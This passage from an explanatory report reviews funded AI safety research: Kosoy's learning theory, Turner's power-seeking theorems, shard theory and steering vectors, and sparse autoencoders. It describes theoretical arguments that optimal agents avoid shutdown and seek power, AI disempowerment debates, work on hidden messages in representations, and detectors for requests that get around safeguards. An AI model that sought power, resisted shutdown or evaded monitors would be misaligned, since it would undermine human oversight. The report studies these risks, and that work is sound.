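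The agent remains cautious about anything it can't learn to predict. If nobody knows how the chances change between rounds, a lever that has paid well may stop paying as soon as the agent switches to it. Aryal and colleagues consider it correct to ignore past winnings in that case. An agent that applied this reasoning too widely would miss many good opportunities, so its performance depends heavily on which hypotheses its designers give it.

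### The distance from present AI systems

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that agent foundations would help much if deep learning led to powerful AI. Kosoy's results are still far from the systems that companies build. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for tasks with several steps has a better bound on regret than earlier ones, but it is not computationally efficient, and they don't know whether any efficient algorithm could match that bound. The 2026 predictors are efficient, but their guarantees apply to mathematical sequences much simpler than human language.

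Aryal and colleagues described their program as the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only decisions that do not affect later situations.

They also tried it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses the agent's choice in advance. In their version, an open box holds $1, and a closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, taking only the closed box is worth 10*a* on average, and taking both is worth 1 + 10(1 − *a*). Taking only the closed box is better when *a* is above 0.55, and the agent did this in those cases. But the team had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that the method can represent a world that responds to the agent's policy, but not that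 an agent could discover such a world.

The theorem about tasks with several steps also assumes that the agent can start again after each attempt, but in reality some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy lists these "traps" among the problems she wants the theory to handle in her funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. She also hopes to explain how learners exploit the way the world's regularities are built from simpler parts. She thinks this might explain why deep learning works so well on new examples, or lead to competing algorithms with strong guarantees. Either result would make her work much more relevant to present systems, but she has not achieved one yet.

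### CORAL and the shortage of people

Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). According to the same undated application, its team was Kosoy and Appel, and it had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a donor lottery, the LTFF, MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The LTFF and MIRI had paid their small grants directly to Kosoy, and these were by then part of a larger budget.

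According to Kosoy's LessWrong profile, her PhD research and her work for CORAL are the same. She is therefore no longer strictly independent, although her research continues the agenda she was already pursuing on grants.

Because so few people work on the agenda, errors may go unnoticed, and it could stall if Kosoy stopped. To bring in others, she posted video lectures in 2024 and asked in early 2025 who might want to join a mentorship programme. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has also listed her as a mentor on its *Agent foundations* page.

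Aryal and colleagues' experiments are evidence that newcomers can use at least the simpler parts of the theory. Fourteen people carried out the project with a mentor, Paul Rapoport, through a training programme called SPAR, and neither Kosoy nor Appel was an author. The group drew on introductory posts that Brittany Gelb published on the Alignment Forum in 2025. They applied the basic definitions to small games, which is much easier than proving new theorems.

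AI now does some of the work that a larger team might do. For the third sequence paper, Kosoy created the core mathematics and wrote the introduction with minimal AI help. AI models, mainly Claude Fable 5, then wrote most of the remaining text from her detailed notes, filling in technical details and correcting some minor errors, and she reviewed the result. This lets a small group produce papers faster, but it does not by itself give the agenda more human experts who can judge its direction.

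The second and third sequence papers acknowledge ARIA, Survival and Flourishing Corp and Coefficient Giving. They mention neither the LTFF nor MIRI, which turned towards policy in 2024. The papers do not state the amount of Coefficient Giving's support for Kosoy or the reasons for it, so the support does not necessarily mean the funder has dropped the doubts about agent foundations it had when it was called Open Philanthropy.

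CORAL applied for funding to cover about a year's salary and costs for a third researcher. The application raised nothing on Manifund, the website where Kosoy posted it.

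## Alex Turner: from power-seeking theorems to steering vectors

While the LTFF was supporting him, Alex Turner moved from theorems about idealised agents to an informal theory of how training gives an agent its values, and in 2023 he began running experiments on language models. For most of that time, Oliver Habryka, who explained the fund's reasons for paying Turner, disagreed with him about what to study.

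Turner was strictly independent for only a short time. Daniel Filan introduced him on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a graduate student at Oregon State University, where Prasad Tadepalli advised him. In 2022 he had a research fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. By November 2023 he was working at Google DeepMind.

### Six grants and a sceptical funder

| Year | Amount | Purpose |
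|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $30,000 | PhD research on limited agents |
| 2020 | $30,000 | When and why proposed AI designs seek power |
| 2021 | $30,000 | Defining the problem of avoiding side effects |
| 2022 | $31,500 | Addition to his CHAI stipend for 12 months |
| 2023 | $115,411 | Steering vectors, for a team of five |
| 2023 | $220,000 | A year of research on shard theory and interpretability |

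The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report lists the 2020 grant among those made outside the normal round. The $115,411 covered stipends, office space, and travel.

The fund had approved the $220,000 but not yet paid it when Habryka described the grant in Bergal and colleagues' report. It probably paid at least part of it later, because the page *Alexander Turner* from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a related fund with the same grantmaking team, credits the grant with one finished paper. Neither source gives the amount Turner received. He may not have needed the full year's stipend, since he had joined Google DeepMind by November.

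Habryka wrote that he disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's research. He had been unexcited about the work on power-seeking and only slightly more excited about shard theory. Yet he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years. Turner had done high-quality work within the directions he chose and often contributed usefully to other people's discussions.

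Habryka also had a more unusual reason: he had expected Turner's general approach to be fruitless, but it had produced more insight than he expected. He thought it was more important to reward work that showed he was at least partly wrong than work whose effects he could already predict. A fund that follows this rule can correct its own mistakes about which topics are promising. But the rule only helps people whose work a manager already knows well, such as Turner, who had been publishing for years.

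The $220,000 was about six times the fund's average grant. Habryka based it on his usual rule of industry pay minus 30%, which implies that Turner could have earned about $314,000 there. If the stipend also included the extra 20 to 40% that Habryka thought self-employed people needed, the implied industry salary is between $224,000 and $262,000. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund acknowledged that the stipend was high and justified it by citing Turner's earning potential and the quality of his earlier research.

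### From side effects to power

Turner began in 2018 with the problem of side effects. An agent rewarded only for reaching a goal might, for example, push a crate into a corner where nobody can get it out. Turner's method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve randomly generated objectives. A stuck crate makes it harder to achieve any objective that involves moving it, so the penalty encourages the agent to go around the crate.

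The method worked in tiny simulated worlds and later in larger, more chaotic ones. In 2024 Turner wrote that it had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He had expected advanced AI to come from agents trained in simulated games, but it came from language models, which can usually infer that someone who wants a clean room doesn't want broken vases.

Turner needed a way to measure changes in what an agent can achieve in order to penalise them. From 2019 he used a similar measure to study *instrumental convergence*, the older claim that some things, such as staying alive or acquiring resources, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. Philosophers and AI researchers had argued for this informally, and Turner thought he could prove it.

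### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to room A, where the agent stays forever. The right door leads to a hallway, where the agent can choose to stay forever in room B, C or D. Each room's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution.

Each of the four rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right door is best three times in four for an agent that cares about its average reward in the long run. With 1,000 rooms behind the right door, it would be best more than 99.9% of the time. This advantage depends on the agent's patience, because an agent that cared only about its next reward would compare room A with the hallway, and each would be better half the time.

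Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result that does not require random rewards. They start with any reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to each state of the world, and consider every way of rearranging the same rewards among the states. If the four rooms have rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. Six put the 10 in room A and favour the left door, while the other 18 favour the right.

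The theorem applies when one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, as rooms B, C and D contain a copy of room A. In that case, at least as many rearrangements favour ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one, which is what the paper means by "most". This general guarantee is weaker than the three in four in the example, which comes from counting the rooms.

Turner and his co-authors define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve different goals from there:

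POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from there on. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are uniformly random between 0 and 1, power is 0.5 in room A and 0.75 in the hallway, because the best of three random rewards is higher on average than a single one.

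Being shut down is like entering room A. If a ghost catches the player in *Pac-Man*, the player is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player that survives can reach thousands of other situations. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore avoid the ghost, even if the rewards have nothing to do with the game's score.

Seeking power is not always optimal. In a small environment from the paper, one move leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with a power of 0.67, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions. This can happen because power measures how well the agent could do on average, while the theorem is about how many reward functions favour each move.

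### What the theorem says about trained systems

The theorem covers optimal policies, which always take the best possible action, in worlds with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Real AI systems are rarely optimal and see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues stated these limits and wrote that they had not proved superintelligent AI would seek power. They also did not know when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it away from others, which doesn't happen in the example with the doors because nobody else wants the rooms.

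Another limitation is that "most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, while developers choose rewards deliberately. A developer who wants the agent to go to room A can put the highest reward there. Turner and his coauthors acknowledged this too, but thought it might be hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that AI systems would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently, and argues that the theorem does not establish the stronger claim. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

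A reward function can include fairness and concern for others, so the bank robbery is not a counterexample to the theorem. But a randomly shuffled reward function would almost never include them. The theorem therefore has little bearing on how a system will behave if its training has given it these values, and whether training can do this reliably is a separate question.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about that question. He told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused. This shows that a model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model would do when pursuing a goal on its own.

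Turner came to regret focusing on optimal policies. A critic had told him that they were the wrong thing to study. The critic argued that the best possible human brain for reproduction would probably contain vast knowledge from birth, but that we learn nothing from this about how people actually behave. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that the critic had been right and that failing to listen had made his work much less useful.

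By October 2024 Turner sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper to stop it misleading people about what training is likely to produce. He was still proud of the mathematics, and thought the theorems might describe agents that plan using goals they represent internally. Habryka thought the work was worth doing, but regretted its formal, academic presentation, which he thought had repeatedly led readers to overestimate the strength of the results. The paper had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, but this had not prevented the misreading.

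### Shard theory

In 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope, a PhD student at Oregon State University (AXRP, 2023), asked what training does to an agent, a question the theorem had left open. They called their answer *shard theory*.

The theory starts from the way reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to a reward. The agent doesn't have to want the reward, or even represent it. Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top right corner of a maze. Training may strengthen both a tendency to approach cheese and a tendency to head for that corner. If someone then moves the cheese, the two tendencies draw the mouse toward different places.

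Turner and Pope called such tendencies "shards". A shard is active only in some situations, and when several are active, each inclines the agent towards certain plans. A person might have a shard for drinking juice, which is active when there is juice in the fridge, and another for looking after a friend, which is strongest when the friend is in the room. The person's behaviour depends on which shards are active, so no single fixed goal describes it well.

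*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* quotes a list of nine main claims that a LessWrong user, LawrenceC, drew up. Besides these ideas about how shards work, the list includes three about training:

- The reward function is a poor description of what the trained agent tries to achieve.
- The order of an agent's experiences strongly affects its values, and its architecture matters less.
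- Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing when and how they reward it.

If these claims are true, alignment may tolerate more error than many theorists thought. In a common argument for AI risk, a powerful agent pursues one goal to the exclusion of everything else, so even a small error in that goal could be disastrous. An agent made of shards could have an imperfect mixture of values and still give human welfare considerable weight.

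There is some evidence that training gives agents several partly separate goals. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It also learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This shows that a simple agent did not learn the intended goal, but not that developers could reliably choose a better mixture of values.

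The main objection is that shard theory does not explain how a collection of shards becomes a capable, rational agent. An agent whose tendencies conflict wastes effort, so it may learn to settle the conflicts and act more consistently. It could then closely resemble the single-minded agent in the older argument. LawrenceC's list includes the prediction that shards capable of planning will take power from the others, which lends this some support.

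Turner did not produce a full answer. He said he had more ideas but got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. He was also frustrated by readers who told him everyone already knew what he was saying, but who did not seem to him to understand it. He still thinks the theory is broadly correct, but wishes he had stated its claims more precisely and called it a "frame". He also finds it harder to apply to chatbots than to agents in mazes.

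### The mouse and the cheese vector

Turner moved to experiments at the end of 2022. AI was advancing quickly, and he was tired of arguing on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, a co-author of the power-seeking paper, had also told him that the way to win people over to a theory was to use it to do something they couldn't.

In early 2023 Turner and several trainees from the MATS programme studied a network that controlled a simulated mouse in a maze. Shard theory predicted that the network would have several goals, and the team found that the mouse was drawn both to the cheese and to the top right corner. They then looked for a way to strengthen or weaken each attraction.

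A neural network processes its input in layers, and the numbers that each layer passes on are called *activations*. The team recorded the activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set from the first to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations as the mouse moved, the mouse ignored the cheese. They made a similar vector for the corner, and adding it made the mouse more likely to go there.

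*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that the cheese vector worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector therefore seemed to represent cheese near a particular location rather than cheese in general. The corner vector, by contrast, often worked in other mazes.

After seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models.

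### Steering GPT-2-XL

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, adapted the method to text. They worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. At each layer, it represents every word or part of a word as a list of 1,600 numbers. The method has five steps:

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".
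2. Run each prompt through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. Whatever the prompts have in common, such as being a single capitalised word, largely cancels out.
4. Multiply the difference by a number that sets the strength of the effect.
5. Add the result to the activations at the same layer when the model reads the user's prompt, then let it continue as usual.

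The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and requires no training. Given the words "I hate you because", the ordinary model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". For examples like this one, the team chose the most striking of three attempts. Some vectors failed, and after an hour of trying, the team had not found one that made the model speak French.

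Their more systematic tests used a vector for weddings:

- **Topic:** With the vector at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without it.
- **Prediction:** The team took sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of which mentioned weddings. The vector made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings and hardly affected its predictions of other sentences.
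- **General knowledge:** On nearly 30,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences about everyday facts, the vector made almost no difference to how often the right answer was among the model's top guesses.

Steering worked less well on other topics than on weddings. When the team tested a range of them, with another model as judge, the continuations were on topic only 5 to 20% more often than without steering, and the vector for "art" fell short of that range. The team did not test whether steering affects a model's reasoning.

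Researchers already knew they could often predict a feature of a text, such as its sentiment, from a model's activations, but a model might contain this information without using it. Adding the love vector changes what the model writes, which shows that the model uses this direction in its activations, at least for the prompts the team tried.

Earlier researchers had steered language models and coined the term "steering vector", but they had to run an optimisation process to find each vector. Turner's team only had to subtract the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another. Another group independently developed a similar method at about the same time to make models more truthful. That group did not rely on shard theory, so the success of steering does little to confirm the theory, even though the theory led to Turner's maze experiments.

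### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

In later experiments on Meta's OPT model, Turner and colleagues compared steering with prompting, the simplest way to change what a language model writes. They measured how toxic the model's continuations were and how often it could continue a film review with the opposite sentiment.

| Method | Toxicity | Disfluency in the toxicity test | Negative review turned positive | Positive review turned negative |
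|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.134 | 8.9 | 44.5% | 17.5% |
| Prompting | 0.200 | 54.3 | 36.5% | 30.7% |
| Steering | 0.112 | 13.8 | 56.4% | 43.2% |

Steering outperformed prompting in every comparison, though it reduced fluency somewhat. But OPT had been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, and asking it to be less toxic made it more toxic. The results are therefore weak evidence about prompting a modern assistant. On the newer LLaMA-3, steering lowered toxicity only from 0.114 to 0.108.

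The team claimed the best results so far at turning negative reviews positive, but the claim depended on using LLaMA-3, where steering succeeded 66.9% of the time. On OPT, steering succeeded 56.4% of the time and a rival method 62.4%, though the rival method's text was much less fluent.

They did not compare steering with fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters through further training. They expected fine-tuning to remain more flexible and doubted that steering could teach a model a new skill. But steering takes much less compute, and users can adjust its strength continuously.

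In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues made the method less dependent on a lucky choice of prompts. They averaged the difference in activations over many pairs of examples, such as factual and made-up answers, and added the result to the model's activations throughout its response. They reported that steering could add to the effects of fine-tuning and prompting. Turner and Evan Hubinger, the former LTFF guest manager, were co-authors.

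Later comparisons were less favourable for steering. In 2025 tests on two of Google's small Gemma models, prompting controlled the output best and fine-tuning came second. At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors to try to raise Gemini's benchmark scores. The vectors helped an early version of Gemini, but the next version responded much better to prompts. Steering no longer beat prompting, and they ended the project.

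Turner's team had argued in 2023 that steering might bring out abilities that no prompt could. A model trained on text by eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians, but never by an eloquent mathematician, will assign a low probability to eloquent mathematics and rarely produce it. Steering might activate eloquence and mathematical ability at once. This argument was reasonable for models that only imitate their training text, but it is weaker for models trained to follow instructions, because a user can ask for eloquent mathematics.

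Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which companies generally do not give their customers, so mainly researchers and developers use it. In 2024, Anthropic used a related technique to make a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The company had found the right direction with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features.

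Researchers are still refining the method. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), which cites Turner's work, aims for better results while changing less of the model's activity. Arb Research lists only four papers from 2025 under inference-time steering, though it lists activation engineering and persona steering separately.

### At Google DeepMind

Turner's later work at Google DeepMind also compares a model's activations on two prompts, but uses the comparison in training. Language models often change their answers for bad reasons. For example, a model that knows what 2 + 2 is may give a wrong answer if the prompt adds that a maths expert usually chooses it. *Consistency training* trains the model to respond as if the misleading addition were not there. One version trains it to give the same answer with and without the addition, while the version that Turner's team introduced trains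 it to produce matching activations. Both versions made models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash more resistant to flattery and to prompts designed to get around their safeguards.

The LTFF's preferences do not explain Turner's choice of topics. He was working on side effects before his first grant, and Habryka was unenthusiastic about both the power-seeking theorems and shard theory. Their interests matched only when Turner took up steering, which Habryka called an obvious thing to try that might help and wanted the field to explore thoroughly. But Turner gave other reasons for moving to steering, and he made his first steering vector while following up his own theory.

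Cost affected what Turner could do. His team lists a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory as the hardware for its steering experiments, which a small grant could easily cover. Outsiders can't inspect or change Gemini's activations, so Turner had to work for a leading company to continue this kind of research on its best models.

He still works with newcomers to the field. MATS's *Alex Turner* page lists him as a mentor and includes the maze experiments and the work on Llama 2 among his groups' results.

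## Sparse autoencoders: an interpretability method tried early by independents

Alex Turner's team could make a steering vector for weddings because it already knew which concept it wanted. Interpretability researchers also hoped to find concepts that nobody had thought to look for in a model. In September 2023, five researchers, most of them without a job in the field, published evidence that a simple tool called a sparse autoencoder could find such concepts in language models.

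### Why single neurons are hard to read

Explaining a neural network one neuron at a time, the obvious approach, is difficult because many neurons respond to unrelated things. A researcher learns very little from knowing that such a neuron is active. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

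One possible cause is *superposition*. A feature is anything about the input that a network represents, such as the text being in Korean. If each feature had its own neuron, a network could represent only as many features as it has neurons. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. The combinations overlap, so features can interfere with one another, but this does little harm if only a few features are active at once.

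Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and three features:

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 0 |
| Citation | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dialogue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If neuron 1 is at −0.5, the text could contain a citation or dialogue. Looking at both neurons shows which one it is, as long as only one feature is active. If all three features are equally active, they cancel out and both neurons are at zero, as if the text had none of them.

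Superposition may not fully explain why single neurons respond to several things. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still did. They explained this with a hypothetical network that has one on-off neuron and must predict the next word for four equally common kinds of text. Its prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron picks out one kind and about 0.7 if it separates two kinds from the other two, so training favours the second arrangement, even though it makes the neuron harder to interpret.

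### How a sparse autoencoder works

Working out three features from two neurons is normally impossible, because it means solving two equations for three unknowns. Robert Huben explains in *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023) that it becomes possible if we assume that only a few features are active at a time and that their strengths are never negative.

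A sparse autoencoder is a small network built on this assumption. Its *encoder* turns a model's activations into a longer list of numbers, one for the strength of each candidate feature. Its *decoder* then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Nobody tells it what the features are. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the formulas are:

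- **Encoder:** c = ReLU(Mx + b)
- **Decoder:** x̂ = Mᵀc
- **Loss:** ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the strengths in c)

Here x is the model's activations, and each row of M is the direction of one candidate feature. The encoder measures how far x points in each direction, adds an offset b, and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The decoder multiplies each direction by the encoder's result for it and adds up the products. Training adjusts M and b to reduce the loss, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, weighted by α.

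Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions in the table, b is zero, and the text contains a citation, so x is (−0.5, 0.87).

1. The encoder compares x with each direction and gets −0.5 for Korean text, 1 for a citation and −0.5 for dialogue.
2. It replaces the negative numbers with zero, which leaves 0, 1 and 0.
3. The decoder multiplies the citation direction by 1 and rebuilds x exactly.

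The penalty matters because other lists would rebuild x just as well. Strengths of 2, 3 and 2 give the same activations, since equal amounts of all three features cancel out. If α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for that list and 0.1 for the citation alone, so training favours the simpler list.

The method becomes less accurate as more features are active. If the text is in Korean and contains a citation, this encoder finds the right two features but gives each only half its true strength. The penalty also lowers strengths in general. For the citation alone, the loss is lowest at a strength of 0.95, although the true strength is 1.

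### Conjecture's interim report

Neuroscientists were using related methods to study vision in the 1990s, and another group applied one to language models in 2021. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, a London AI safety start-up, published the direct forerunner of the 2023 work, an interim report titled *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

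They first made artificial data from features they had chosen, with twice as many features as dimensions. To their slight surprise, a simple autoencoder recovered almost all of the features, even though it could have reconstructed the data well while finding the wrong ones.

The results on a small language model were much less clear. Autoencoders of different sizes often found different features, and the team had no list of true features to check them against. The team found very weak evidence that the model had more than 100,000 features and worried that, for the largest models, extracting features might take more compute than training the model. Sharkey later regretted giving the number, because many people read too much into it. He also strongly suspected that the team had not trained these autoencoders for long enough.

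Conjecture released the report unfinished so that others could start building on it quickly. By June 2023, people were posting replications on LessWrong, and Huben published his explanation that month with help from Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham. All three co-wrote the September paper, and Sharkey supervised the project.

### Who the five authors were

| Author | Position in 2023 | Known support |
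|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | MATS trainee, affiliated with EleutherAI | MATS and the LTFF |
| Aidan Ewart | Mathematics undergraduate, affiliated with EleutherAI | LTFF |
| Logan Riggs | Affiliated with EleutherAI | LTFF |
| Robert Huben | No affiliation listed | Open Philanthropy |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | None listed |

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that publishes open language models and works with many volunteers. Sharkey had moved from one AI safety organisation to another, so he was not independent. Ewart (2024) described himself as an undergraduate at the University of Bristol who did independent research in his free time. The other three appear to have lived on grants or a training stipend.

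The LTFF was paying two of the authors, Riggs and Cunningham, before they took up sparse autoencoders, according to its records. Bergal and colleagues list two grants of $40,000 to Riggs, under the name Logan Smith, in 2022, one for language-model tools to help alignment researchers and the other for shard theory. Cunningham received $20,000 that October to study how to stop AI systems from hiding messages in representations that look readable.

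The fund's grants for the new topic came later. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues date three of them to October 2023: $40,000 for Riggs, $35,923 for Cunningham and $7,929 for Ewart's part-time work. Cunningham's grant was partly for drafting the paper, which was already public. The fund seems to have supported these researchers while they changed direction, but there is no sign that it suggested the topic. Conjecture's report and Sharkey's supervision are more likely to have led them to it.

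### What the September paper found

The team studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models from EleutherAI with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained autoencoders on the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

To measure how interpretable a feature was, the team showed GPT-4 passages in which the feature was active and had it write a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature would be in other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. For example, the description "Words beginning with W" scored 0.55, while a vague description about actions scored −0.11.

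The team compared 150 features from the autoencoder with 150 from each of several alternatives, including the individual numbers in the residual stream, random directions, and two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The autoencoder's features scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as those from independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage.

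A readable feature might still not affect the model's behaviour, so the team also edited the features. In one test, they gave Pythia-410M an unfinished sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives someone a snack. The natural completion is "Bob".

1. The team replaced Bob with Vanessa and recorded which features were active.
2. It went back to the original sentence and copied in the recorded strengths, one feature after another.
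3. After each change, it measured how close the model's predictions were to those for the sentence about Vanessa.

Editing the autoencoder's features brought the predictions equally close with fewer and smaller changes than editing principal components.

The team also traced a *circuit*, a chain of features in successive layers that together produce a behaviour. The team started with a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M that predicts a closing bracket. They switched off features one at a time in the layer before to see which ones the bracket feature depended on most, then did the same for earlier layers. This produced a tree of features that people could mostly understand, but it was a single case study.

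The autoencoders also lost a good deal of information. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next words it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40. Accuracy fell smoothly as the team raised α, with no obvious best value, which is some evidence against a single correct list of features.

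### Why people without a lab could do it

Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single A40 graphics card. An autoencoder for Pythia-70M's residual stream, with twice as many features as the stream has dimensions, needs about half a million weights, less than 1% of the model's parameter count. The models and the text were free to download, and the data needed no labels.

The cloud company CoreWeave provided EleutherAI with computing power for the project, and OpenAI gave credits for scoring features with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A researcher with a small stipend and no such connections could have trained the autoencoders, but might have struggled to pay for scoring thousands of features.

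### Anthropic's paper, weeks later

Bricken and colleagues published their results on 4 October 2023. Anthropic had been looking for ways to deal with superposition since its 2022 work, and its team tried other approaches before choosing a sparse autoencoder similar to Conjecture's. The team cited the September paper as independent work on the same idea.

In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), Huben listed the differences. The independents trained their autoencoders on about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words), while Anthropic used 8 billion. Only Anthropic revived features that had stopped activating during training. But Anthropic's language model was much smaller, with a single layer and, by Huben's estimate, about 13 million parameters.

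Anthropic's largest autoencoder had 131,072 features for 512 neurons, and so about 134 million weights, roughly ten times as many as the model it was meant to explain. Conjecture's worry about how much compute the method needed was therefore reasonable, at least for anyone who wanted a very large number of features.

People disagree about how much the independent paper added. Linchuan Zhang of the LTFF thought the combined work of independents and Anthropic on sparse autoencoders was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. An unnamed senior figure in technical AI safety strongly objected to the fund's account, arguing that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because only Anthropic had enough evidence to justify others building on it. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and said he lacked the expertise to judge.

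The September paper included evidence from models with many layers, which Anthropic's paper lacked. It also passed peer review and appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. But Anthropic was already working on the problem, so the field would probably have had the method within months anyway. Sharkey estimated that even Conjecture's earlier report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months.

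### Scaling up in 2024

In 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found the feature behind the version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) shows that Cunningham was writing with the company's interpretability team by August. Zhang believed the company had hired more than one of the independents the LTFF had paid to work on the method.

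Huben was less impressed by the larger experiment. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), he noted that the autoencoder's design had hardly changed in eight months. He also thought the names of features could mislead. He estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fitted less than 10% of that feature's activations. He was mainly concerned that researchers might not be able to find a feature they had named in advance, such as one for deception.

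He had already seen a failure of this kind on a small scale. In March 2024 he reported in his newsletter, *From AI to ZI*, that autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 features describing the board in OthelloGPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Another group then reported extremely similar results. Researchers knew which features to expect in OthelloGPT, so they could check what the method had missed, which they usually can't do in ordinary language models.

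### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the method helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). They trained detectors on requests that used certain tricks to get around a model's safeguards, then tested them on requests that used new tricks. They expected a detector built from a few readable features to handle the new tricks better, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

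A *linear probe* did better. This is a simple detector that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, without any autoencoder. The probes needed little compute and were almost perfect. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

At least two of the eight authors had once had grants as independent researchers, so their verdict is unlikely to reflect an outsider's lack of sympathy for the method. Open Philanthropy had given Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent interpretability research, and Callum McDougall had shared a $125,000 LTFF grant with two others to study how networks divide into parts.

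Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* after testing several possible uses, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, and finding that simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team said they had really wanted the autoencoders to win, but each apparent advantage disappeared once they found a strong enough method for comparison. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and the DeepMind one, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

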